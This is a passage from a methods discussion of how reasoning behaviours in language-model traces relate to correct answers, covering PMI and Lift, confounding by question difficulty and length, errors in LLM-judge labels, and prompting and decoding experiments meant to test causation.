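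A comparison within questions holds the question and the model fixed, but one trace may still start with a better idea than another because each token is partly random. Suppose half of the traces on a question start well and 90% of these are correct, while 30% of the others are correct. If a behaviour appears in 80% of the traces that start well and 20% of the rest, but has no effect on correctness, 78% of traces with it will be correct, compared with 42% of traces without it. This difference of 36 points is larger than the one for confidence calibration in the thinking model.

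Nyandwi and colleagues accept this limitation, saying that a trace already on a productive path may both express well-calibrated confidence and reach the correct answer. In a sample of traces by thinking models, they found that four behaviours (confidence calibration, self-correction, hypothesis testing and uncertainty acknowledgment) first appeared before the model committed to an answer 91% to 99% of the time, on average about a third of the way through the trace. But a good or bad start could still come before both the behaviours and the answer.

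### Length and complexity

Long traces have more room for every behaviour, and they may be long because the question was hard or the model's reasoning went wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues therefore divided traces into five groups by word count and recalculated Lift in each. Confidence calibration and knowledge alignment still had the highest values, and self-correction, hypothesis testing and uncertainty acknowledgment still had lower ones.

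They used the same groups to check whether thinking models show these last three behaviours more often only because their traces are longer. In the text data, all three were more common in thinking models in every group except the shortest. In the image data, uncertainty acknowledgment was more common in thinking models in all five groups, self-correction in four and hypothesis testing in three. Length explains only part of the difference between the models.

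Length is hard to adjust for because it can also be a result of the behaviour. A model that finds a mistake and redoes a calculation writes more words, and adjusting for length compares its trace with one that used those words for something else. This removes part of the benefit of self-correction if self-correction helps by making the model do more work, but it removes some confounding if extra length mostly comes from confusion on hard questions. The data don't show how much each of these contributes, so it's best to report results with and without the adjustment. Li and colleagues divide by the logarithm of trace length when they measure how often elements appear, but don't mention doing so for PPMI.

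The check by complexity is harder to interpret. The judge gave each trace a complexity score from 1 to 5, and Nyandwi and colleagues calculated Lift separately at levels 2, 3 and 4. On images, the Lift of self-correction rises from +21.9 at level 2 to +39.8 at level 4, while the Lift of confidence calibration falls from +81.5 to +61.8. Uncertainty acknowledgment has negative Lift at all three levels. Nyandwi and colleagues take the similar ranking of behaviours at each level as evidence that neither length nor difficulty produced the ranking.

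The judge scores the complexity of the response, not the difficulty of the question. A hard question that a model answers in two careless steps would get a low score. Level 5 is also defined as complex reasoning "with hypothesis testing and self-correction", so the score depends partly on two of the behaviours under study. Traces with both behaviours should mostly be scored at level 5, so the self-correcting traces at lower levels are an unusual selection. Word counts avoid this circularity, but comparing several traces of the same question controls for difficulty better than either word counts or the judge's score.

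### Behaviours that respond to trouble

Backtracking and self-correction usually follow a mistake, while most traces without them probably had no mistake to correct. Comparing the two groups can therefore make these behaviours look harmful even when they help.

In the next example, backtracking is useful. Traces that never run into an error reach the correct answer 95% of the time. After an error, traces that backtrack reach it 60% of the time, compared with 20% for traces that don't. The two columns differ only in how many of the 1,000 traces run into an error.

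| | Fewer errors | More errors |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 600 traces | 200 traces |
| Error, then backtracking | 200 traces | 400 traces |
| Error, no backtracking | 200 traces | 400 traces |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 51% |
| PMI of backtracking (nats) | −0.196 | 0.163 |

Backtracking raises accuracy after an error by 40 points in both columns, but its PMI is negative when errors are rare and positive when they are common. When errors are rare, most traces without backtracking contain no error, so they are more accurate than traces with backtracking. When errors are common, more of the traces without backtracking contain an error and end in a wrong answer.

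The association between backtracking and success also changes sign in the data of Li and colleagues. On algorithmic problems, backtracking has an NPMI of −0.173 with success. On the 30 problems that both people and models solved, the average score for the presence of backtracking, on a scale from 0 to 2, is higher in correct model traces (0.34) than in incorrect ones (0.13). Human traces show almost no difference (0.20 and 0.23).

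Several things could explain the change. The 30 problems are story, diagnosis-solution and case-analysis problems, not algorithmic ones. Only about a fifth of the 450 model traces on them are incorrect, so the average of 0.13 is based on roughly 90 traces. Weaker models may also have written many of the incorrect traces. These models show fewer elements of every kind, so their traces would make backtracking look like a sign of success.

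The scores on the 30 problems also count partial presence and adjust for length, while NPMI uses a yes-or-no label. The length adjustment is too small to explain the difference by itself, because doubling a trace from 5,000 to 10,000 characters would lower its score by only about 8%. Models were correct on about 80% of the 30 problems, compared with an average of 62.4% on well-structured problems in the large collection, so a higher error rate, as in the example, is not an obvious explanation either. Calculating NPMI for both sets of problems, model by model, would rule out some of these explanations.

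### Looking only at traces with a failure

If a behaviour matters mainly after a failure, it makes sense to look only at traces that contain one. Nyandwi and colleagues had their judge mark seven kinds of failure in each trace, such as invalid inferences and skipped steps. Their Recovery Rate is the share of traces with at least one detected failure that still reach the correct answer. Across 4,778 such traces, it was 39 points higher with self-correction than without it. That difference is much larger than self-correction's overall Lift of +12.4 on text and +20.1 on images, and close to the 40 points in the invented example.

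The result is consistent with the idea that self-correction repairs mistakes. However, selecting traces by failure can itself create an association, because whether the judge finds a failure depends on the answer. Traces with no detected failure were 96% to 99% correct, so almost all incorrect traces end up in the selected group. Correct traces enter the group only if the judge notices a flaw, and self-correction makes a flaw easier to notice.

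Suppose self-correction has no effect, and 300 of 500 traces with it and 300 of 500 traces without it are correct. The judge finds a failure in every incorrect trace, in 40% of the correct traces with self-correction, and in 10% of the correct traces without it. Selecting the traces in which the judge finds a failure leaves 120 correct and 200 incorrect traces with self-correction, a recovery rate of 37.5%. It leaves 30 correct and 200 incorrect traces without self-correction, a rate of 13.0%. The selection alone produces this difference of more than 24 points.

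The definition of failure has a second problem. One of the seven kinds of failure is the lucky guess, which is always correct, so it counts as a recovery even if the model never noticed or repaired anything.

A large share of the recoveries seem to be lucky guesses. On LogiQA2, the comparison models were 58.4% accurate and recovered from 24.5% of failures. If 97% of their traces without a detected failure were correct, about 13% of all their traces must have been recoveries. The judge labelled 11.8% of their traces as lucky guesses, which would be about nine in ten of the recoveries. For thinking models, the same assumption puts recoveries at about 5.5% of traces on LogiQA2 and 11% on MATH-500, while the judge labelled 4.4% and 7.9% of traces as lucky guesses. The comparison models' higher Recovery Rate on LogiQA2 may therefore reflect more lucky guessing rather than better repair.

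In the text data, self-correction also appears in 46.2% of lucky guesses, compared with 18.2% of incorrect traces, so some of the 39 points probably comes from traces in which the judge thought the model had been lucky. Researchers could easily recalculate the figure without lucky guesses. A stricter approach would have the judge look for an error without seeing the final answer or anything the model wrote after the error. Among traces with an error, researchers could then check whether the model answered correctly more often when it corrected itself. They could also edit failed attempts out of traces, but that would be an experiment rather than an adjustment to existing data.

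### Behaviours that occur together

A behaviour can also have a positive PMI just because it tends to appear alongside another behaviour that raises accuracy. Suppose behaviour X raises accuracy from 50% to 80% and appears in half of 1,000 traces. Behaviour Y has no effect on accuracy, but it appears in 70% of the traces with X and 10% of the traces without X. Then 76% of the traces with Y are correct, compared with 57.5% of the traces without Y. Y has a PMI of 0.160, about three-quarters of X's 0.208.

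Reasoning behaviours often occur together. Nyandwi and colleagues found that self-correction, hypothesis testing and uncertainty acknowledgment form a cluster. A trace that contains one of the three also contains each of the others 58% to 80% of the time. The other six behaviours form a second cluster, with rates of 60% to 100%. The lift for a single behaviour therefore partly reflects how the other behaviours in its cluster are associated with correct answers.

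On the 30 problems that both people and models solved, Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 28 elements were more present in correct model traces than in incorrect ones. Some of these elements may reflect the same thing, such as a stronger model writing a fuller trace. An average of PPMI over the 28 elements could therefore count one association many times, which would make it weaker evidence than 28 separate associations.

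One remedy is to measure one behaviour's association with success while holding another behaviour fixed. Nyandwi and colleagues did this for confidence calibration in the image data. Its Lift was +43.9 among traces that described the image accurately and +73.5 among traces that did not, so accurate description doesn't explain all of the association between calibration and success. Lift had less room to be high among the accurate traces because 87.8% of them were correct.

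Splitting the data like this soon produces groups that are too small. Regression can handle many behaviours at once. Logistic regression models the log odds of success as a weighted sum:

log [ p / (1 − p) ] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and each x is a feature of the trace, such as whether a behaviour is present (1) or absent (0). The coefficient β₁ is the change in the log odds when x₁ rises by one and the other features stay the same. In the example with X and Y, a regression that includes both would give Y a coefficient of about zero.

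*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* predicts success with a regression of this kind. The regression has roughly 75 features, including the trace's total length, the share of tokens in each of eight kinds of episode, and the number of times the trace moves from each kind to each other kind. With so many features and only 500 traces, ordinary regression would fit a lot of noise, so the study uses the Lasso, which adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the coefficients and sets some of them to exactly zero. Fifty features kept nonzero coefficients.

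| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Moves from exploring to monitoring | +0.41 |
| Moves from exploring to analysing | +0.31 |
| Moves from reading to verifying | +0.27 |
| Share of tokens spent verifying | +0.21 |
| Total length | −0.36 |
| Moves from exploring to answering | −0.41 |
| Moves from exploring to verifying | −0.45 |
| Share of tokens spent exploring | −0.54 |

The features are on a common scale, so a coefficient of +0.41 means the odds of success are about 1.5 times as high when the feature is one standard deviation higher. The coefficient for verification can be positive or negative, depending on what comes before it. A yes-or-no label for verification would combine checks made straight after reading the problem with checks made in the middle of exploring, even though their coefficients have opposite signs.

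When features overlap, the Lasso may keep one and drop another that is nearly as predictive, so a zero coefficient doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant. More importantly, the regression adjusts for length and other episodes but not for the model or the question. The traces come from 100 olympiad-level problems, and models may well explore more on the ones they can't solve. The coefficient of −0.54 for exploring could therefore reflect difficulty as much as any harm from exploration.

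Adding a term for each model and each question would control for this. In the example of the easy and hard questions, a regression without a question term gives the behaviour a coefficient of −0.98 (the logarithm of 0.38), and adding the term makes it positive. With only about five traces per question, conditional logistic regression would be better, because it compares correct and incorrect traces of the same question without estimating a separate coefficient for each question. Questions on which all five traces are correct or all five are wrong would again drop out.

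## Errors in the behaviour and success labels

The comparisons so far depend on every trace being in the right cell of its two-by-two table. But an LLM judge usually assigns the behaviour label, and often the success label, and it makes mistakes. The effect of these mistakes on PMI depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether they are related to the outcome.

### Errors unrelated to the outcome

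Behaviour A from the worked example appears in 500 of 1,000 traces, 360 of them correct, and has a PMI of 0.182. Suppose the judge gives the wrong behaviour label to a random 10% of traces. It misses 36 correct and 14 incorrect traces that contain A, and wrongly adds 24 correct and 26 incorrect traces that don't. The traces labelled with A now include 348 correct and 152 incorrect ones, so their accuracy falls from 72% to 69.6% and PMI falls to 0.148. Random mistakes in the success label have a similar effect: if 10% of those labels are wrong instead, PMI is 0.153.

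Labelling errors distort PMI more for rare behaviours. Behaviour B appears in only 100 traces, 40 of them correct. With the same 10% error rate, the judge detects B in 90 of those 100 traces but also labels 90 traces that don't contain it, so half of the traces labelled with B are mistakes. PMI moves towards zero, from −0.405 to −0.160.

The false alarms cause the error in PMI. If the judge makes no false alarms but misses some traces with A at random, the traces it finds are still 72% correct on average, and PMI stays at 0.182. The accuracy difference shrinks, because the missed traces are counted in the group without A. Missing 20% of the traces with A lowers it from 24 points to 20. A strict judge is therefore better for PMI than a lenient one, as long as its misses are unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

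### Errors related to the outcome

A judge that is told whether an answer is correct may label an ambiguous passage as showing a behaviour that isn't there when the answer is right, or dismiss a real check as superficial when the answer is wrong. Such errors can create an association between the behaviour and correct answers where there is none.

Suppose a neutral behaviour appears in half of the 600 correct traces and half of the 400 incorrect ones, so its PMI is zero. The judge wrongly marks it as present in 20% of the correct traces that lack it (60 traces) and misses it in 20% of the incorrect traces that contain it (40 traces). The table compares the result with behaviour A after random errors.

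| | A, random errors | Neutral behaviour, outcome-related errors |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with a wrong label | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled present, answer correct | 348 | 360 |
| Labelled present, answer incorrect | 152 | 160 |
| True PMI (nats) | 0.182 | 0 |
| Measured PMI (nats) | 0.148 | 0.143 |
| Measured accuracy difference | 19 points | 19 points |

The measured results are almost the same, although one behaviour has a real association with success and the other has none. The judge is right about 90% of traces in both cases, so its overall error rate doesn't distinguish them. Collecting more traces wouldn't help, and comparing traces of the same question wouldn't help either if the judge can tell which of them are correct.

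Researchers can correct for both kinds of error if they know how often the judge is wrong. Among correct traces, the true share that contains the behaviour is:

true share = (labelled share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

The same formula applies to incorrect traces. For the neutral behaviour, the judge finds the behaviour in 60% of correct traces, with a false-alarm rate of 20% and no misses, so the true share is (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 50%. It finds the behaviour in 40% of incorrect traces, with a miss rate of 20% and no false alarms, so the true share is 0.40 / 0.80, also 50%, and the association disappears. The correction requires separate error rates for correct and incorrect traces, and the people who measure those rates shouldn't know which traces are correct.

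### Confidence calibration

In the study by Nyandwi and colleagues, the judge, GPT-4o, receives the question, the correct answer and the model's full output. It then fills in a single form covering the behaviours, the failures and whether the trace reaches the correct conclusion, so it labels behaviours with access to the outcome. The confidence calibration label is the most open to question, because in the text data accuracy is 99.6% for traces with it and 20.0% for traces without it.

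A wrong answer given with expressed doubt can still be well calibrated. The judge found expressed doubt in about 970 of the roughly 3,150 incorrect text traces, but labelled about 20 incorrect traces as calibrated, which is at most 2% of the doubtful ones. For the frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, about 230 incorrect responses expressed doubt, and the judge labelled about one of the incorrect responses as calibrated. In many of the doubtful traces, the doubt may have been about the wrong step, or the final answer may have been confident anyway, but it is hard to believe that this was true of nearly all of them.

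In one of the published examples, the question is which way a skater faces after spinning 2,250 degrees. The model switches between east and west, writes that it is confused and gets the answer wrong. This example appears only under uncertainty acknowledgment. Two other examples, in which the model expresses confusion and then answers correctly, appear under both uncertainty acknowledgment and confidence calibration.

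Nyandwi and colleagues checked their labels in several ways, one of which uses lucky guesses. If the judge had based the calibrated label only on whether the answer was correct, it would have given that label to every lucky guess, but it did so for only 3.4%. This is good evidence against simple copying of the outcome. But the same judge decides, in the same form, whether a trace is a lucky guess and whether it is calibrated, so rating the reasoning as poor could determine both labels. The check also covers only correct answers, so it can't show whether the judge withheld the calibrated label from incorrect traces that deserved it.

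They also compared GPT-4o with three other judge models on 600 MATH-500 traces, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It depends on how common the behaviour is as well as on how often the judges agree. If two judges each find a behaviour in half of the traces and agree on 90% of them, kappa is 0.80. If they each find it in 10% of the traces, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44.

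Across the three comparisons, kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.81 for confidence calibration, 0.53 to 0.82 for self-correction, 0.71 to 0.79 for uncertainty acknowledgment and 0.51 to 0.59 for hypothesis testing. The average over all behaviours was lower, at 0.46 to 0.56, and self-awareness was among the labels with weaker agreement. Comparing judges can expose random errors and the quirks of one model, but not a bias that all the judges share. They might well share such a bias if they all saw the correct answer, and Nyandwi and colleagues don't say whether they did.

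The human check could be the most informative. It covered 120 text traces and six behaviours, and people agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of the 720 decisions (κ = 0.90). If 5% of the labels for a neutral behaviour were wrong, and every error favoured an association with success, its Lift would be about 10 points, far below the 79.6 points for confidence calibration. But this limit only holds if people labelled the traces independently and without knowing the outcome, and the paper doesn't report whether they did. They agreed with GPT-4o more closely than any other model did, as might be expected if they reviewed its labels instead of labelling the traces from scratch.

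Another check is to flip a share of the labels at random and recalculate Lift, repeating this 1,000 times. The table shows the average Lift, in percentage points, for five behaviours in the text data.

| Behaviour | Prevalence | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alignment | 64.0% | +80.3 | +62.3 | +45.7 |
| Confidence calibration | 52.7% | +79.6 | +63.6 | +47.7 |
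| Evidence citation | 81.7% | +49.1 | +31.7 | +20.6 |
| Self-correction | 24.2% | +12.4 | +8.8 | +6.0 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | 24.2% | −13.9 | −9.8 | −6.8 |

The ranking hardly changes, except that the top two behaviours swap places. When a fifth of the labels are flipped, evidence citation loses 58% of its Lift and confidence calibration loses 40%. Evidence citation loses more because few traces lack it, so mislabelled traces soon make up much of that small group. The Lift of hypothesis testing, which was already near zero, changes sign in 29% of trials at the same flip rate. The flips are independent of the outcome, so this check doesn't measure the effect of errors that depend on it.

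Finally, Nyandwi and colleagues tested how well probes, their classifiers of a model's internal activity, could predict each label. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a trace with the label than to one without it, where 0.5 is chance. For confidence calibration, the AUC was 0.775 in the thinking model and 0.849 in the instruct model. It was about as high when they used only correct traces (0.771 and 0.889). This is evidence that the label is neither random nor a copy of correctness, because a probe could not predict random labels, and a copy of correctness would not vary among correct traces. But a probe can also learn to predict a biased label if the bias follows something in the trace, such as how smoothly the reasoning runs. Such bias would matter most in incorrect traces, but too few of them had the label to test the probes there.

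The checks make it very unlikely that the confidence calibration labels are random noise or a copy of the outcome. They don't show how much of the behaviour's Lift comes from the judge knowing the answer. A direct test would remove the correct answer from the judge's instructions and the final answer from the trace, then relabel a sample and compare the results. Even then, a capable judge could solve the easier problems itself, so the labels might still depend partly on the outcome.

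### Presence and quality

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can produce a misleading association if a behaviour is defined to include being right. The image labels described earlier are an example, with a Lift of −3.3 for mentioning the image and +60.9 for describing it accurately. Describing it accurately has the higher Lift on every benchmark, at +71.7 on VisualPuzzles, +54.3 on MathVista and +45.1 on MMMU. The Lift for mentioning it is +12.1 on MathVista and near zero on the other two.

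A label that requires accuracy partly restates success, because a model that misreads the image will usually get the question wrong. A behaviour called "reaches the correct answer" would be the extreme case, with a Lift of 100 points and the highest possible PMI, but it would be useless as advice. Some labels in the same form come fairly close to this. "Context understanding", defined as interpreting the question correctly and using the right values, has a Lift of +76.8. The opposite failure label, "context misread", has a Lift of −76.8, so the two labels record practically the same judgement.

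Nyandwi and colleagues don't count context understanding among their nine main behaviours, but knowledge alignment is similar. The judge must answer no if the model applies the wrong knowledge, so the label requires the model both to use domain knowledge and to choose it well. The self-correction label only requires the model to revise an earlier statement, whether or not the revision is an improvement. Part of the gap in Lift between the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked behaviours comes from whether the label requires the model to perform the behaviour well.

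The judge may have used the self-awareness label, which is meant for recognising that information is missing, as a general mark of careful reasoning. It found self-awareness in 52.6% of thinking models' traces on MATH-500, although mathematics problems normally supply everything needed to solve them. In the text data as a whole, the label appears in 56.7% of correct traces and 4.6% of incorrect ones, whereas one would expect a model that is short of information to fail more often. Such use of the label would also fit the weaker agreement between judges.

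It is also harder to judge whether a behaviour was done well than whether it is present. *Reasoning Jury* tested model judges on 200 solutions to competition problems in which people had marked every faulty step. When Claude Opus 4.6 flagged a step, it was right 81.7% of the time, but it found only 62.5% of the faulty steps. GPT-5.4 did clearly better, and several open models did worse. Three combined runs of one open model, gpt-oss-120b, beat Opus 4.6, mostly because they caught errors that a single judge would miss. Combined runs would still share any bias from seeing the same final answer.

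The simplest remedy is to use two labels for each behaviour. For checking, one label would record whether the model made a check and the other whether the check was sound. If only sound checks are associated with correct answers, telling a model to check more often may achieve little.

### Success without a fixed answer

Errors in the success label are easiest to overlook on open-ended problems. Li and colleagues graded answers to these problems against reference responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the 30 problems that both people and models solved, GPT-4.1 judged each answer five times, and an answer counted as correct if the majority of those judgments rated it at least as good as the reference.

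Accuracy on dilemmas isn't on the same scale as accuracy on problems with a fixed answer. By the study's definition, a dilemma has no solution that satisfies everyone. Average accuracy was 69.8% on dilemmas and 61.7% on algorithmic problems, and Qwen3-32B scored 94.5% on dilemmas and 78.2% on algorithmic problems. The higher scores on dilemmas show only that GPT-4.1 often rated the responses as highly as Claude's, not that dilemmas are easier. A reference model other than Claude would set a different standard.

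The accuracy scores also changed between versions of the paper. On dilemmas, they ranged from 3.2% to 99.1% across models in the earlier version and from 16.5% to 94.5% in the revised one. The two versions use different collections of traces, so the change can't be attributed to grading alone. But PMI compares accuracy when a behaviour is present with overall accuracy, and both depend on these scores.

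GPT-4.1 supplies both labels, so a bias towards polished writing could lead it to find more cognitive elements in polished traces and also pass more of their answers. Suppose half of the traces are polished, and polish is unrelated to the quality of the answer. GPT-4.1 finds an element in 60% of polished traces and passes 70% of their answers. For plain traces, the figures are 40% and 50%. The element would then have a PMI of 0.033 with success, even if the two were otherwise unrelated. If the gaps were much larger, with figures of 80% and 80% for polished traces and 20% and 40% for plain ones, the PMI would be 0.182.

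This matters for the finding that elements predict success better on ill-structured problems, because the judge's preferences affect grading more there than when it is checking a number. Average PPMI was about 0.13 higher on ill-structured problems than on well-structured ones. A strong preference for polish could explain all of that difference if it affected most of the 28 elements, but a mild one would explain only a small part. Using one model to label the elements and a different one to grade the answers would be a simple precaution.

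The same caution applies to human traces. Li and colleagues found that logical coherence separated correct from incorrect traces much more clearly in people than in models. The human traces were automatic transcripts of people thinking aloud, and 20 of the 30 problems were open-ended. A rambling transcript could get a lower coherence score and also make a reasonable answer look worse than Claude's.

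Even yes-or-no questions can lack an agreed answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the conclusion follows in each of 200 short arguments. One argument starts from the premise that 2 + 2 is not 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is outside. This is valid in classical logic, but most people would reject it. The answers based on formal logic and everyday judgement differ for 120 of the 200 arguments.

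On arguments like the one about the car, reasoning models almost never gave the everyday answer. One model explained its choice by rewriting the statement in logical symbols. If researchers labelled "translates the problem into formal logic" as a behaviour, it would probably be associated with success under the formal standard and with failure under the everyday one. The traces and behaviour labels would be the same under both standards.

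### Correct answers with invalid traces

A fixed answer makes success easier to grade, but a correct answer can still come with an invalid trace. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) checked traces without human or LLM judges by using iGSM, a collection of computer-generated arithmetic word problems. The generator records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check every step of a trace.

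In their example, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea. To find the number of organs per manatee, the model should add the glands and the ilea. If it uses the number of manatees in place of the number of glands, it gets the same total, because both numbers are 21. The step is then wrong even though the arithmetic and the final answer are correct.

Puduppully and colleagues trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. Within that range, correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, so a judge that looks for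 calculation mistakes would miss them.

They then trained other models on damaged traces. One model, trained on traces from unrelated problems, never produced a valid trace but still answered 81.7% of the problems in the training range correctly, mainly the short ones. Another, trained on traces with some words out of order, also never produced a valid trace but did about as well as the model trained on clean traces. These are tiny models with deliberately corrupted training, so the rates don't carry over to large reasoning models. But the results show that a model can be highly accurate even when its written steps are not a valid derivation. A PMI calculated from such traces would describe text that doesn't lead to the answer.

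How much this matters for a behaviour depends on whether the behaviour is common in traces that are correct for the wrong reasons. In the text data of Nyandwi and colleagues, roughly 6% of traces are lucky guesses, which normally count as successes. The table gives estimates of how Lift would change, in percentage points, if lucky guesses counted as failures.

| Behaviour | Lift, any correct answer | Lift, lucky guesses counted as failures |
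|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | +79.6 | about +92 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | about +5 |
| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | about −3 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | −13.9 | about −21 |

Self-correction loses more than half of its Lift, and its PMI falls from 0.141 to about 0.07, because it is nearly twice as common in lucky guesses as in traces overall. Confidence calibration gains because the judge almost never finds it in lucky guesses. The same judge labelled both calibration and lucky guesses, so the gain may reflect the judge's overall impression of a trace more than calibration. An independent check of validity would settle this, but a program can rarely provide one outside artificial problems like those in iGSM.

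## Testing whether a behaviour causes success

PMI and the accuracy difference compare traces that happen to contain a behaviour with other traces. The causal question is what would happen to accuracy if researchers added the behaviour to a trace, or removed it, and left everything else unchanged. For a check at one point in a trace, the effect would be:

effect = P(success | text so far, check forced) − P(success | text so far, check prevented)

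Both terms have the same model, question and earlier text, so none of these can be a confounder. A within-question comparison would let the earlier text vary, so it could be a confounder. The text after the check may differ between the two terms, and that difference is part of the effect.

The effect also depends on how often the model already uses the behaviour and whether researchers suppress or increase it. If a model already backtracks after most of its errors, preventing it from backtracking could make it much less accurate, while making it backtrack more often would help little.

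Researchers have approached the question in several ways, each with its own difficulty.

| Method | What researchers change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions before the trace | A prompt can affect many behaviours at once |
| Editing | A passage in the trace, after which the model continues | Removing a passage also removes the information in it |
| Resampling from a partial trace | Nothing before the cut; the model continues many times from the same point | The success rate rates all of the text so far, not one behaviour |
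| Training | The model's habits | Training can also change knowledge, style and trace length |

### Prompts built from successful orderings

Li and colleagues tested whether models do better when they follow the order of elements most associated with success. For each problem type, they listed the seven elements, and the links between them, in the "successful" topology they had built from NPMI scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each list into instructions, which ranged from 344 words for story problems to 1,215 words for dilemmas. The dilemma prompt starts with selective attention, so the model first picks out the values, people and constraints that create the conflict. It then develops the options, chooses a way to decide between them, examines the decisive details and checks that its conclusion is consistent.

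They tried these prompts on 15 open models and 11 problem types. For each combination they drew 50 problems, half of which the model had originally answered correctly, so they could detect harm as well as improvement. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the models divided into three groups of five by overall accuracy.

| Models | All types | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas only |
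|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 |
| Middle | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Weakest | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| All 15 | +0.9 | +2.6 | +4.4 | +10.0 |

Li and colleagues suggest that following a long plan while solving a problem is too demanding for weak models. But the results vary a lot within the weakest group. Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B gained 21.3 points on ill-structured problems and lost 22.7 on well-structured ones, while OLMo-3-7B gained 6.7 points overall.

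The way the team obtained the unguided answers matters, because they chose problems partly by whether the original answer was correct. Suppose a strong model has a 90% chance of success on half of all problems and a 50% chance on the rest. Researchers pick equal numbers of problems that it got right and wrong, and the model then answers them again without guidance. It will get about 66% right instead of 50%, because some of its original errors were bad luck. A weak model with chances of 10% and 50% would get about 34%. If researchers compared new guided answers with the original ones, guidance that had no effect would therefore seem to help strong models and harm weak ones, which is the pattern in the table.

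The baseline probably consisted of new unguided answers. Li and colleagues don't say so, but they report an unguided accuracy of 59.0% for the strongest group, whereas the original answers would give 50%, or about 53% after allowing for problem types on which a model had made fewer than 25 errors. The comparison is fair if the answers were new, but some of the bias would remain if the team only graded the old ones again.

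A fair baseline would show that the prompts helped the strong models, but not that the ordering did. Li and colleagues don't describe a control prompt with the same elements in typical or random order, and a long set of sensible instructions might help with dilemmas in any order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote both the guidance and the reference answers for open-ended problems, so guided answers may have scored better partly because they resembled Claude's. Without a control prompt of similar length by the same writer, we can't attribute the 9.7-point gain to the NPMI ordering.

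### Prompting for high-lift and low-lift behaviours

Nyandwi and colleagues used prompts to encourage particular behaviours in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In the high-lift prompt, they asked for confidence calibration, knowledge alignment and self-awareness, the three behaviours with the highest Behavioral Lift. In the low-lift prompt, they asked for doubt at every step, with caveats even where the model was fairly confident. They compared both prompts with a baseline that had no behavioural prompt, using 500 questions from MATH-500, 550 from the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro and 448 from GPQA.

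The table gives changes from the baseline in percentage points, with 95% intervals for accuracy.

| | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High-lift prompt** | | | |
| Accuracy | +5.8 (+2.6 to +9.0) | +3.6 (+0.5 to +6.7) | +0.7 (−3.8 to +5.1) |
| Confidence calibration | +3.4 | +4.4 | +0.5 |
| Knowledge alignment | +8.0 | +3.8 | +5.8 |
| Self-awareness | −3.4 | +5.7 | +1.8 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | −21.2 | +2.0 | −18.1 |
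| **Low-lift prompt** | | | |
| Accuracy | −4.6 (−9.0 to −0.2) | −12.1 (−16.4 to −7.7) | −3.5 (−8.3 to +0.9) |
| Confidence calibration | −24.3 | −23.0 | +7.7 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | +42.6 | +34.2 | +25.6 |

The high-lift prompt improved accuracy on the two mathematics sets, but it's unclear how. Calibration never rose by more than 4.4 points. Even if its pooled Lift of 79.6 points were entirely causal, the rise on MATH-500 would add only 2.7 points to accuracy, less than half of the gain. The same calculation for knowledge alignment gives 6.4 points on MATH-500, enough to account for the gain there, but it also predicts a gain of 4.7 points on GPQA, where accuracy hardly changed. Less doubt can't be the whole explanation either, because doubt fell sharply on GPQA without much benefit and rose slightly on MMLU-Pro Math, where accuracy improved.

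The frequency of the labels may also have changed because accuracy changed. The judge rarely gives the calibration and knowledge alignment labels to wrong answers, so anything that produces more correct answers will probably make both labels more common.

The low-lift result is easier to interpret, since the prompt raised the share of traces expressing doubt to between 94% and 99%, and accuracy fell on all three sets, clearly on two. But the model expressed this doubt because the prompt told it to. In the earlier within-question comparison, the thinking model was about as accurate with expressed doubt as without it. Expressing doubt when a step looks wrong may be harmless or useful, even if doubting every step hurts accuracy. The prompting result therefore doesn't show that training a model to hide its doubts would help.

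Nyandwi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and acknowledge that each prompt changes several properties of a trace at once. Testing a neutral prompt of the same length would at least show whether extra instructions help regardless of their content.

### Choosing the next behaviour during generation

Researchers can also intervene while the model is writing. In *InjectRBP*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) divide traces into segments and use each segment's opening words to label it as one of six behaviours, including exploration ("Alternatively") and verification ("Wait"). As the model reasons, they draw the next behaviour at random, with probabilities that depend on the previous two behaviours, and insert words that start it. The model then writes the rest of the segment.

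They first took the probabilities from each model's own correct traces. Across four Qwen3 models and four benchmarks, accuracy rose in ten of the sixteen cases and fell in six, with an average gain of 0.7 points. Nearly all of the gain came from AIME25, a benchmark of only 30 problems where accuracy varied by several points between runs. On MATH, accuracy fell slightly for all four models.

Copying correct traces is a weak test of association, since a behaviour can be common in correct traces just because it is common in all traces. Wu and colleagues also tried a method that uses incorrect traces. It estimates how often traces succeed after each behaviour in a given context, and gives less weight to estimates based on few cases. This is closer to following a smoothed PMI score. The average gain was 2.3 points, or 0.9 without AIME25, so the associations may partly show which behaviours help.

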